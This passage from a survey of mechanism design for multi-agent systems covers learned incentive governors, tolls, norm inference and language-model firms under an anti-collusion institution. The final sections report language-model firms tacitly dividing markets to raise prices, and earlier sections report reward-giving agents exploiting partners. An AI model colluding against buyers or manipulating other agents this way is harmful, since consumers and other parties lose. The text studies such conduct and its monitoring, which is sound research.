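*Vᵢ* is the payoff it expects from the game, *Pᵢ* is the payment it expects from the governor, and *ηᵢ* is the size of its learning steps. The governor has a setting *g* that determines the payments. Changing *g* has no direct effect on the agents' total payoff *V*, so the governor estimates what *V* will be after the agents' next step and adjusts *g* to raise that:

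Δ*g* = *η*₀ × Σᵢ *ηᵢ* × (∂²*Pᵢ*/∂*g*∂*θᵢ*) × (∂*V*/∂*θᵢ*)

The first bracket measures how strongly a change in *g* would push agent *i* towards cooperation, and the second measures how much that push would raise the total. In the experiments, *g* was a set of numbers inside a small neural network. Baumann and colleagues added a small charge for each payment so that the governor would not waste money.

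In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 whatever the other does, and raises the two agents' total payoff by 2. If *g* is a bonus for cooperating, both brackets are positive, so the governor keeps raising the bonus. Once the bonus exceeds 1, the agents start learning to cooperate.

The rule works best if the governor starts early. Both brackets are proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the agent's current probability of cooperating. Baumann and colleagues started their agents at 25%. At 1%, the product of the two brackets would be about 360 times smaller, so the governor would adjust its bonus that much more slowly.

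They tested the rule on three games, with ten runs of 4,000 rounds each, and then switched the governor off for another 4,000 rounds. The last three rows give the probability that both agents cooperate.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Payoff if both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defecting against a cooperator | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Cooperating with a defector | 0 | 2 | 0 |
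| Without a governor | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With a governor | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After payments stopped | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation outlasted the payments only in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium without them. The agents had been stuck in a worse equilibrium, and temporary payments were enough to move them to the better one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains by defecting as soon as the payments end. The same is true in chicken, but the gain is only 0.5, and the runs differed widely. Cooperation in chicken may still have been falling when the experiment ended.

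Even a governor that has to stay may not have to spend much. In the prisoner's dilemma, it began by rewarding cooperation, which cost little because cooperation was rare. When cooperation became common, it switched to fining defection, and the amounts it handed out fell towards zero. A governor with unlimited money could skip the learning and pay each agent whatever the other earns, so that each earns the most when their total is highest. But that would cost 6 in every round of mutual cooperation.

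### What the governor had to know

These results depend on the governor seeing each agent's *θᵢ* and knowing how it learns. Baumann and colleagues describe how a governor could infer these numbers from the agents' actions, but left testing that for later. They did test a governor that had to estimate expected payoffs from the rounds it observed. With this governor, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in chicken, but stayed at 96% in the stag hunt. It also gave out between four and eleven times as much in incentives per round.

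In another variant, the governor had no budget and could only move money from one agent to the other. This restriction made little difference in chicken, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was still 91%. In the stag hunt, cooperation averaged 69%, with a spread that suggests full cooperation in about seven runs and none in the other three. Transfers are of little use when both agents defect, because the governor cannot fine both and can only take money from one to pay the other.

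Baumann and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma with ten agents, which again learned to cooperate with high probability. But all the agents were very simple, each with a single number to adjust and no memory of earlier rounds.

### Agents that pay each other

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), agents learn to reward one another without a central governor. Each agent considers how a reward will change what the recipient learns, and aims to raise its own payoff rather than the total.

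In one game, two agents are in a room, and one has to pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, before the other can leave and gain 10. Ordinary learning agents never solved this. Agents with a simple extra action for giving rewards solved it only sometimes, because the benefit of giving a reward appears in later games and ordinary learning credits an action only with what happens in the current game. With the look-ahead, one agent learned to reward the other for pulling the lever, and their combined score came close to the maximum of 9. In a harder game, where apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river, one agent cleaned while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

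An agent that can reward others can also use those rewards to exploit them. When Yang and colleagues paired such an agent with an ordinary one in a prisoner's dilemma, it rewarded its partner for cooperating and defected itself. Their combined score was about −3, compared with −2 for two reward-giving agents, which both cooperated. The paper leaves open how to prevent this misuse.

Another weakness is that the size of the payments has to suit the game. Yang and colleagues capped them at 2 or 3, enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. If every payoff grew tenfold, the dilemma would be the same but the cap would be too low. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the payoffs during training and found that Yang's agents cooperated much less in three of four games. Another method, with payments of a fixed size,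 failed in nearly all cases.

Their own method bases each payment on the difference between two agents' payoffs. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest payoff to its neighbours. They reply with the gap between that payoff and their own average, and both sides adjust their rewards by the gap. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this swaps the 5 and the 0 when only one agent defects. A lone defector then gets 0 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating, and an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 5 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. The swap makes cooperation the better choice in any prisoner's dilemma.

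This cooperation survived the rescaling, apart from brief dips when payoffs came close to zero. But the proof covers only changes that affect all agents equally. If one agent's payoffs are in pence and the other's are in pounds, the gap between them is meaningless. The agents also have to report honestly, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could penalize agents that did nothing wrong.

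### Learning taxes when costs are private

A tax authority has to set rates without knowing how hard work is for each person. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a governor taxes four simulated agents that build houses, without seeing their different skill levels. The governor learns a model of how the agents respond and uses it to choose taxes. It scored higher than two standard learning methods on the product of equality and productivity. At least one of those methods raised equality but greatly reduced output.

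*LLM Economist* (2025) uses a language model as the governor, which proposes tax schedules to a population of simulated workers, who then decide how much to work. The governor reached 84.9% of the benchmark for social welfare. Its instructions were to explore new schedules and to stick with good ones. Removing the sentence about exploring lowered the result by 7.0 percentage points, while removing the one about sticking with good schedules lowered it by 21.9. Apparently, a governor can lose more welfare by changing the rules too often than by searching too little.

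These results come from particular simulations, whereas *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee. In the paper, a governor has a target action for each agent but doesn't know the agents' costs. It charges or pays each agent a rate per unit of its action, and alternates between two ways of setting the rates. In some rounds it sets them at random and uses the agents' responses to fit a formula for their costs. In the others it calculates them from its current formula.

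As the formula improves, the governor tries random rates less often. The share of rounds it spends on them falls roughly sevenfold between round 10,000 and round 1 million. Its average loss per round, compared with a governor given the costs at the start, shrinks towards zero. In a simulation with three players, the errors fell at about the rate the theory predicts.

The guarantee requires that the formula can represent the agents' true costs. When Vasileiou and colleagues simulated players whose costs the formula could only approximate, the rates stayed slightly wrong however long the governor learned. The agents must also respond to each round's rates by playing that round's equilibrium. The theory doesn't cover an agent that accepts a small loss now to mislead the governor, like the fishing crew that pretended to prefer heavy fishing. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic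 Games* (2026) extends the approach to systems that change over time, with a governor that resets its payments each season based on noisy records of earlier seasons.

### A test on people

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a governor in simulation and then let it govern real people. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round the governor divides units from the pool among them, and each player decides how much to return and how much to keep. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200. If the governor hands out the whole pool and the players return about 71% of it, the pool refills completely and they can keep about 14 units each per round. If the whole pool is split equally, a player who returns nothing keeps 50 units that round, but if everyone does that, the pool is empty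 and the game ends.

This governor uses the size of each player's next allocation as an incentive, without fining anyone or restricting what players do with their units. Choosing those allocations well is hard, and simple rules can fail. If everyone always receives an equal share, players can benefit from the others' contributions without contributing themselves. Making shares proportional to what each player last returned creates a different problem, because someone who returns nothing gets nothing and can never contribute again.

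Koster and colleagues recorded people playing under various rules and trained neural networks to imitate them. The governor then learned by trial and error on these virtual players to maximize the total that players kept. In the first experiment, 40 new groups played under the trained governor and 40 under each of three fixed rules.

Players kept about 150% more under the trained governor than under the proportional rule, the best of the three. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.2 instead of 0.4 (0 means that all players keep the same amount). Under the proportional rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none of them still had all four players taking part. Under the trained governor, 65% lasted all 40 rounds, and more than half of those still had all four.

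The governor had learned to exclude players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then to bring them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. Koster and colleagues turned this second behavior into a simple rule. With *R* units in the pool, the rule splits a share *w* = (*R*/200)²² equally among all players and divides the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. The equal share is the whole pool at 200 units, about a third of it at 190, and about a tenth at 180.

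In a second experiment, the simple rule did about as well as the trained governor. In a third, a retrained governor produced a larger total, but the simple rule led to more equal outcomes, and players found it fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may partly account for those opinions, since they explained how the simple rule worked but described only the trained governor's goal.

The trained governor also continued to work well as players gained experience. When groups played three games in a row, they kept more with each game under the trained governor and less under the proportional rule. All the players came from an online recruitment site and lived in Britain or the United States, and the stakes were small. The method also needs many records of how the governed behave, which would go out of date if an agent's owner replaced it with a new model. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms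 via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the harder case of a network, where each participant is also a local pool and exchanges resources only with its neighbours.

### Tolls against road closures

None of these studies compares incentives with restrictions. Oesterle compares them for road traffic, where a governor can charge a toll for a road or close it. He supplied the closures for this comparison himself. He had already trained a governor to find closures in a network of five roads, and it learned to close the shortcut. That training ran for 500,000 steps, although five roads allow only 32 combinations of open and closed.

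The toll on each road follows a formula that Guni Sharon and colleagues published in 2017, which sets the toll in proportion to the traffic delay (the current travel time minus the time on an empty road). The toll adjusts gradually as traffic changes. Drivers choose a road at each junction based on current travel times and tolls. Oesterle gives each driver a "value of money", the extra travel time the driver would accept to save one unit of toll, so a driver with a value of 0 ignores tolls.

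On a random network with 59 junctions, closures and tolls each cut the average travel time by about 3%. Both also cut it on a family of networks built from copies of Braess's paradox, where closures cut it by a few percentage points more than tolls did.

The choice of networks favours closures, because Oesterle searched for a random network in which closing a single road would help, and the best closures in the Braess networks were known in advance. Tolls can also help where closures cannot, as on the two parallel roads described earlier. There, this toll formula would split the drivers evenly if they value a unit of toll as much as a minute.

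### Who gets the fast road

In Oesterle's simulations, closures affected all drivers alike, whatever their value of money, but tolls did not. With tolls on the random network, travel time rose by 0.74 time units for each additional unit in a driver's value of money. Drivers with a value of 5 therefore took about 3.7 time units longer than those with a value of 0, on trips that averaged roughly 17 units.

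The network with 4,000 drivers and a free shortcut shows how this happens. Its narrow roads take no time when empty, so the formula sets the toll on each at its current travel time, with one unit of toll for every minute. The wide roads and the shortcut never slow down, so they stay free, even though the shortcut causes the trouble. Suppose that some drivers ignore tolls and the others count one unit as one minute. Travel times in minutes are then:

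| Policy | Drivers who count tolls | Drivers who ignore tolls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governor | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Shortcut closed | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Tolls, everyone counts them | 45 or 67.5 | – | 64.7 |
| Tolls, half the drivers ignore them | 75 | 60 | 67.5 |

If all drivers take the tolls into account, the tolls produce the lowest possible average travel time. If half the drivers ignore the tolls, they all take the shortcut and crowd both narrow roads, while the others stay on the old routes and take 15 minutes longer. The average travel time is then longer than with the shortcut closed.

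Tolls don't always favour people who care little about money. On the larger Braess networks in Oesterle's simulations, the drivers who minded tolls least had the longer trips. He doesn't explain this reversal. One possible cause is that drivers respond to current delays, so those who ignore tolls may all take whichever road is fastest at that moment and then get stuck there.

Oesterle also adds the tolls to the drivers' travel costs, which makes tolling look much worse. In the example, too, when everyone counts the tolls, time and tolls together cost each driver the equivalent of 90 minutes, compared with 80 without a governor. But the governor collects the tolls and could pay them back in equal shares. Each driver would then receive the equivalent of about 25 minutes, and the net cost would be 64.7 minutes for everyone. So the drivers bear a heavy cost only if the governor keeps the money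 or spends it on something they don't value.

Unequal effects also depend on how the governor designs the toll. *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity* (2024), which applies its method to the San Francisco Bay Area, uses the fact that different sets of tolls can lead to the same minimum travel time. The governor can then choose the set that best balances equity and welfare, or charge different groups different amounts. However, in the simulations of *Time-Equitable Dynamic Tolling Scheme For Single Bottlenecks* (2020), the toll that left no gap between groups produced the smallest total benefit, and the toll with the largest benefit had the largest gap.

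Closing a road can delay drivers with urgent trips, a drawback that Oesterle's measure of fairness misses. A driver may ignore a toll because of wealth or urgency. A surgeon on the way to an emergency would pay 45 to arrive in 45 minutes, but with the shortcut closed, the trip takes 65 minutes and the surgeon can't pay to shorten it. Oesterle's value of money can't distinguish wealth from urgency because it records only how a driver trades time against tolls. If most of the drivers who ignore tolls are rich, the toll lets them buy a faster trip while making others worse off, but if most are in a hurry, it gives the road to those who need it most. A closure also does the most harm to people whose route depends on the closed road. For example, when Oesterle's two groups of drivers shared a network, a closure that helped one group slowed the other.

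### Money and the power to block

Incentives work poorly if agents respond very differently to the same payment. Oesterle gives the example of one agent whose payoffs range from 0 to 10 and another whose payoffs range from 100 to 1,000. A fine of 5 could completely change the first agent's behavior but would barely affect the second's. A governor could charge them different amounts, but it would then have to learn each agent's payoff scale, which an agent can gain by hiding.

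Incentives also require a large enough budget or the power to punish. Baumann's results suggest that this requirement can be permanent, even if spending falls towards zero.

Restrictions avoid both problems, but only where the governor can block the action. The operator of a digital platform can reject a forbidden message or trade. On a road, somebody has to put up a barrier, and Oesterle notes that enforcement ultimately rests on physical power.

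Where a uniform restriction cannot reach the best outcome, Oesterle suggests drawing lots, for example by opening a motorway entrance to each arriving car with a probability of 30%. In the network with 4,000 drivers, a daily draw that admitted one driver in eight to the shortcut would match the average of 64.7 minutes that tolls achieve when every driver takes them into account. No driver would pay anything, and over many days all would average the same travel time. But the surgeon would have only a one-in-eight chance of being allowed to use the shortcut on the day of the emergency.

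## Inferring the rules in force from what agents do

An agent that joins an established group may have to infer what the group allows from how its members behave, because many groups never write their rules down. Observed behaviour can also help a designer whose rule is already written and known to everyone. If records of what agents did and how things turned out suggest that the rule forbids the wrong things, the designer can use them to work out what the rule should be.

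### How much an abstention reveals

Suppose a new agent joins a group of trading agents and tries to infer whether they have a rule against approaching each other's customers. It starts with a probability of 0.1 that the rule exists. It estimates that an agent with the opportunity to approach another agent's customer would do so 30% of the time if there were no rule, and 2% of the time if there were one, since agents sometimes break rules.

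An abstention then has a probability of 98% under the rule and 70% without it. By Bayes' theorem, each abstention multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.98/0.70 = 1.4. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after ten abstentions they are

(1/9) × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 3.2

or a probability of about 0.76. If an agent now approaches another's customer, the odds fall by a factor of 0.30/0.02 = 15, and the probability drops to about 0.18. The newcomer would need to see about eight more abstentions to get back to 0.76.

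These numbers depend on how much the agents want to do what the rule would forbid. If they have little desire to do it, their abstaining is almost no evidence of a rule. For example, agents with little to sell to each other's customers might approach those customers only 3% of the time even without a rule. Ten abstentions would then raise the probability of a rule from 0.10 to just 0.11, and it would take about 330 to reach 0.76.

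Other agents' reactions can provide much more evidence. Suppose they would complain about half of all violations if the rule existed, but only 1% of the same acts if it didn't. A violation that draws a complaint raises the probability that the rule exists from 0.76 to 0.91, even though the violation alone would have lowered it. If nobody complains, the probability falls to about 0.10.

### Learning a set of rules by watching

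*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applied this kind of reasoning to a Markov game, in which the current state and all the agents' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. The agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as an orchard thins out and as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some agents look like farmers and others like cleaners, and each has its own territory.

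The game has two kinds of rule. A prohibition forbids an action with a certain result, such as stepping onto a square that has apples and lies in another agent's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, once more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

The newcomer watches three experienced agents that follow five rules. It starts with a list of 68 possible rules and gives each a probability of 5%. For each rule, it calculates how attractive each action would be to an agent that followed only that rule, and it assumes that agents choose more attractive actions more often. This gives the figures that correspond to the 30% and 2% in the example above. The newcomer updates each rule's probability separately and accepts the rule once its probability reaches 95%.

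| Steps watched | Share of the five real rules accepted | Share of accepted rules that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

Three hundred steps is very quick compared with the millions needed by earlier methods that learned norms by trial and error. But by the end, the newcomer had accepted roughly 13 rules, and only about four of them were real.

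Some of the false rules were harmless. An agent that must clean the river when it is 30% dirty must also clean it at 40%, so accepting both rules changes nothing. The newcomer accepted such redundant rules because it updated its belief in each rule separately, without checking whether one rule already explained the evidence for another.

Other inferred rules could cause trouble. The newcomer sometimes concluded that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. The cleaners kept the river cleaner than that, so this rarely happened. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such a rule an accidentally fulfilled prohibition. If the cleaners fell behind, an agent that had learned the rule would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

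The newcomer also missed a real rule because it was hard to follow. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, which meant running after the cleaner, and they often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer gave this rule a probability of only about 0.4. The newcomer could not represent an agent that tries to comply and fails.

In another experiment, agents died and novices replaced them, so a rule survived only if each generation learned it from the last. A ban on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for just 50 steps. Obligations often died out even with lifetimes of 600 steps. They applied to particular roles, so a novice might have only one agent to learn from. That agent might drop a long task halfway because it was unsure of the rule too.

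The method works only because the newcomer already knows that the others want to get apples with as little effort as possible. Without that knowledge, it could not tell whether an agent that leaves a neighbour's apples alone is obeying a rule or just doesn't like apples. The same ambiguity led Oesterle to avoid inferring goals.

### Finding out whose word counts

An agent that learns rules one at a time has to start again whenever a rule changes. If the group has a recognised authority, a newcomer can avoid much of this work by learning whose announcements the others obey. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to build an agent around this idea in *Normative Modules*.

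Before acting, the agent predicts whether the community and each possible authority would criticise an action. Each authority has a weight, which the agent reduces when that authority's verdict doesn't match the community's. If the agent halved the weight each time, an authority that disagreed with the community three times would keep an eighth of its original weight.

The test took place in a simulated farming village, where chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. The other villagers followed a script and criticised anyone who picked the wrong fruit. In the first experiment, one chieftain asked for apples, and the villagers ignored the request. With five villagers around, the agent with the module almost entirely stopped picking apples, while an agent without it kept picking many. With only one other villager, even the agent with the module often obeyed the chieftain.

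In the second experiment, several chieftains competed and the villagers obeyed one of them. The agent with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every condition. The other agent often failed to settle on it, especially when few villagers were there to criticise.

These tests were small, with three repeats per condition and four to eight rounds each. A villager's criticism could name the chieftain whom the newcomer had disobeyed, which made the task easier. Since all the villagers picked the same fruit, the newcomer could also have done well just by copying them. To show that the newcomer had identified the authority, the chieftain would have to switch to plums and the newcomer would have to follow before seeing anyone else do so.

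### Language models among unfamiliar rules

Two studies from late 2026 gave newcomers fewer hints. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put language models into simulated public places, such as a café or a library, with up to nine scripted agents. Each place had one hidden rule, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, or queuing in a zigzag. The rules were deliberately arbitrary so that a model could not know them from its training. A red X appeared on any agent that broke the rule. After 200 steps, the model had to run errands in new situations without breaking it.

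The best model, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the experimenters told it the rule, so it had much more trouble finding the rule than following it. People reached 88%, but that figure uses the best attempt at each rule, so it shows that the task is possible rather than how well a typical person would do.

The models learned mostly from being penalised themselves, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw other agents make 173 moves that would have broken this supposed rule, none of which drew a red X, but it kept its belief until it was penalised itself. In the trading example, a single violation without a complaint cut the odds of a rule about thirtyfold. Here every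 real violation drew a red X, so a newcomer that knew this could have rejected the belief after one unpunished move.

Training helped only a little. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same type, its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned hardly anything from what other agents did. An agent that has to break a rule to learn it is poorly suited to any group where the first violation does serious harm.

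### Habit or obligation

A group may do something regularly without any rule that requires it. If everyone in an office has coffee at ten, a newcomer can't tell whether anyone would object to tea until somebody drinks some.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make this distinction. Two established agents answered exam questions and would discuss them with a newcomer only if its messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. Otherwise they replied "No response." A small model that only remembered earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, and so did a stronger one. The researchers therefore added several kinds of module, each of which rewrote the newcomer's messages to fit the rule it had inferred.

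The modules helped, but they followed rules about inserting a symbol or phrase about 61% of the time and rules about using a word an exact number of times 17% of the time. The simplest design, which edited a message to resemble the established agents' messages without stating any rule, did best on average.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these too, and the setups that followed the real rule best also copied the most habits. In one case the rule required a single symbol, but the module's written description of it also listed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish" as requirements, though these were habits.

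Next, the researchers made copying use up words the newcomer needed for its answer. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents habits such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying and ran out of room for the answer. With the strongest model, both correct answers and compliance with the rule fell by more than half. The word limit itself may account for part of the fall, since the researchers introduced it together with these habits.

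Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and made all the scripted agents share an irrelevant behaviour as well. The model never mistook this behaviour for the rule, and its performance stayed perfect on six of the eight. GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than the models in the other experiment, and a red X points to a particular act, whereas "No response" could refer to anything in a message. The studies don't show which difference mattered more.

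A newcomer can often find out which behaviours are required by leaving out one at a time and seeing whether anyone objects. With one symbol and three habits to test, four messages would be enough if the others always reacted. An observer who cannot intervene has to wait for somebody else to deviate, or look for evidence beyond behaviour. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, looks for such evidence in the agents' expectations and in how they evaluate agents that contribute too little.

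### Revising a written rule from records

A designer who already has a written rule can instead use the records to check whether the rule separates good conduct from bad. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* and tested it on a simulated ten-kilometre motorway.

Each rule has three parts: a condition that switches it on, a state that it forbids, and a deadline that switches it off. For example, once a car enters the second kilometre, it may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. These rules carry penalties but don't prevent violations, and a quarter of the simulated drivers ignored them.

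Each record covers one vehicle's trip. It gives the type of vehicle and, for each kilometre, its top speed and smallest distance from the vehicle ahead. A separate evaluator labels the trip good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reached 100 grams per second, and bad otherwise. The program that revises the rule receives the labels but not the reasons for them. It looks for a rule that the good trips obey and the bad trips break. A rule's accuracy is the share of trips that fit this pattern.

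The program can loosen a rule by making its condition narrower, forbidding less, or letting it expire sooner. It can tighten a rule by doing the reverse, or combine changes of both kinds. It bases these changes on the records. To narrow a condition, for instance, it lists what was true when the rule switched on in trips that broke the rule, such as "the vehicle is a truck", and adds one or more of these facts to the condition with "and". To widen a condition, it finds trips that obeyed the rule but entered the forbidden state while the rule was off, and adds facts from those moments with "or". Finally, it compares the candidate rules and keeps the most accurate one.

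Suppose the current rule forbids all vehicles to exceed 90 km/h between the second and seventh kilometres, and the records contain four trips:

| Rule | Car at 85 (good) | Car at 100 (good) | Truck at 85 (bad) | Truck at 95 (bad) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vehicle above 90 | Obeys | Breaks | Obeys | Breaks | 50% |
| No truck above 90 | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys | Breaks | 75% |
| No vehicle above 80 | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | 50% |
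| No truck above 80 | Obeys | Obeys | Breaks | Breaks | 100% |

Loosening the condition helps, and tightening the limit alone does not, but the best rule does both.

The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of possible facts. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* that finding the smallest revision that fits the records is NP-complete, as is finding a useful social law. The later method therefore considers a limited number of combinations and accepts a rule that is better than the old one but may not be the best.

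### How well the revised rules did

Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed rule. These rules had an average accuracy of 54%. Loosening them raised it to 56%, tightening them to 75%, and freely combining changes to 78%. Loosening helped little because most of the rules were already too lax.

The revised rules were just as accurate on the quarter of the trips that the researchers had held back. They were much less accurate on new trips simulated with no rule in force, at 59%, compared with 50% for the original rules. Vehicles drive differently when nobody limits their speed, so records collected under one rule are an unreliable guide to behavior under another.

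A revised rule will change how agents behave, but accuracy measures only how well a rule sorts past trips, not what happens once a governor enforces it. Suppose a limit of 20 km/h causes a jam in which every trip takes too long and so counts as bad. A limit of 5 km/h that every trip breaks would then have an accuracy of 100%, but enforcing it would make the jam worse. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that in such a case their method can tighten a rule that the designer should loosen. For later work, they suggest collecting records under several rules, or under none, and revising repeatedly as new records come in. In at least one of their simulations practically every trip was bad, so part of the average gain may come from rules that score well by forbidding nearly everything.

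Rules can also interfere with each other, so when a driver has to obey two rules, it matters whether their revisions are chosen together. When the researchers revised a speed rule and a distance rule separately, the average number of good trips per simulation that obeyed both fell from 690 to 641. When they chose the two revisions together, the average was 695.

Labeling is also difficult because the method needs each trip labeled "good" or "bad", but a traffic jam results from many trips at once. If a truck drives the same way on ten days and meets a jam on one of them, nine trips will be labeled "good" and one "bad". The program can still choose a rule that fits the majority, but it cannot determine whether the truck helped cause the jam or just got stuck in it.

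### When several conditions fit

Even a long record of behavior may not show exactly when a rule applies. If a newcomer to the simulated café has seen only agents in orange shirts leave, always by the left door, the rule may apply to everyone or only to those in orange. Both versions are among the rules Li and colleagues used. Seeing more agents in orange leave would not help the newcomer tell which version is in force, but seeing one in green leave would.

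Thresholds raise the same problem. If every recorded vehicle drove either below 70 km/h or above 90, and only the faster ones paid a fine, the limit could be anywhere in between. A newcomer can play safe by staying below 70, but a designer can't, because a limit that is too low delays every driver who could have gone faster without harm. The useful observations are of speeds close to the limit, but agents that know the rule have the least reason to drive at those speeds unless it constrains them.

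### A rule that everyone follows may be a bad one

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also started a group of three agents with no shared rules. Each agent tried out rules it considered possible, the others took its behaviour as evidence, and the group converged on a common set. Many of these rules served no purpose. In nearly half the runs, the agents came to believe that nobody may move while facing east. The agents did not penalise each other, but they were built to dislike breaking any rule they believed in, which was enough for a useless rule to persist.

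An agent that only learns and obeys a group's rules cannot tell a pointless rule from a harmful one. Some researchers think pointless rules can help a group, because they let newcomers see, without losing much, whether its members take rules seriously. But such an agent will follow harmful rules too. Suppose it joins a market where the sellers never undercut one another and punish anyone who does. If it learns well, it will infer the rule correctly and join a cartel by following it. It cannot detect the harm from how the sellers treat each other, because their conduct does not show what the buyers lose.

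The motorway records do include a judgement of the outcomes, but only because somebody chose 450 seconds and 100 grams per second as the criteria. A family living beside the road might have asked for a noise limit, and the program would then have inferred a different rule from the same trips.

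## A market experiment with language-model firms under sanctions

A governor that wants to stop collusion has to decide what counts as evidence of it. This is hard when firms never communicate, because only their output and prices are visible. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had language models run competing firms and looked at how the firms divided production between them. An automated institution warned, fined and occasionally suspended firms whose output looked collusive.

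### Two firms and two goods

Each firm can make two goods, A and B. Firm 1 makes a unit of A for 40 and a unit of B for 50, and firm 2 has these costs reversed. In every round, each firm chooses how much of each good to make, up to 100 units in total. If the two firms together make *Q* units of a good, its price is 100 − *Q*/2. This is the Cournot game described earlier, played in two markets at once.

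If the firms compete, in equilibrium each makes 46.7 units of the good that costs it less to produce and 26.7 of the other. Both prices are then 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. Under market division, each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost good and leaves the other to its rival. Both prices then rise to 70, and each firm earns 1,800 per round.

Market division is a social dilemma for the firms. A firm that also made 20 units of its rival's good would gain 200 in that round and cost the rival 600. If both did so, each would earn only 1,400.

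*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) found that language models often divide this market without being told to. The firms played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. They could not communicate, but each wrote notes to itself for the next round. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up alone in one market and never went back to the other, although returning would have raised its short-run profit. Buyers gained about 27% less than they would have under competition. Cost savings cannot explain the whole pattern, because firms also divided the market when their costs were 49 and 50, where competing firms would make nearly equal amounts of both goods.

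The prompt may have encouraged the models to divide the market, since it suggested that making very little or none of a good could be justified if it raised profit. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested did divide the market, but only a few held back enough output to leave buyers worse off.

### No rules, a written prohibition and an institution

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same market with newer models and a prompt that did not suggest dropping a good. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the other two. That makes six configurations, and each played 15 runs under each of three regimes:

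- **Ungoverned:** the firms are told only to maximize long-run profit.
- **Prohibition:** the prompt also contains a fixed notice that forbids collusion, market division and holding back output. It mentions that regulators may monitor the firms, but nothing happens to a firm that disobeys.
- **Institution:** software monitors the market, imposes penalties and updates each firm on its standing in every round.

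The institution never changes the quantities that a firm chooses, except during a suspension.

### The public rule file

The institution is built around a governance graph, which maps the statuses a firm can have (active, warned, fined, credited or suspended) and the transitions the rules allow between them. Pierucci and colleagues, who set out the theory, want such graphs to define who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized and how evidence is recorded.

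Before the first round, the institution publishes a machine-readable file containing the graph, the fine rates, the time limits and the conditions for recovery. The enforcement software can make only the moves listed in this file, and it records each one in a log that nobody can edit. A digital fingerprint identifies the version of the rules in force. An auditor can therefore trace any fine to the rule and evidence it was based on.

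Each rule has six parts, in a format that extends a five-part "grammar of institutions" proposed by Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom in 1995. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give this example:

| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who does the rule apply to? | Any firm in the market |
| Deontic | Is the act required, allowed or forbidden? | Required |
| Aim | What is the act? | Choose quantities independently |
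| Object | What does the act concern? | The firm's quantity decision |
| Condition | What triggers the rule? | The detector finds evidence of collusion in public market data |
| Or else | What happens then? | The firm moves from active to warned |

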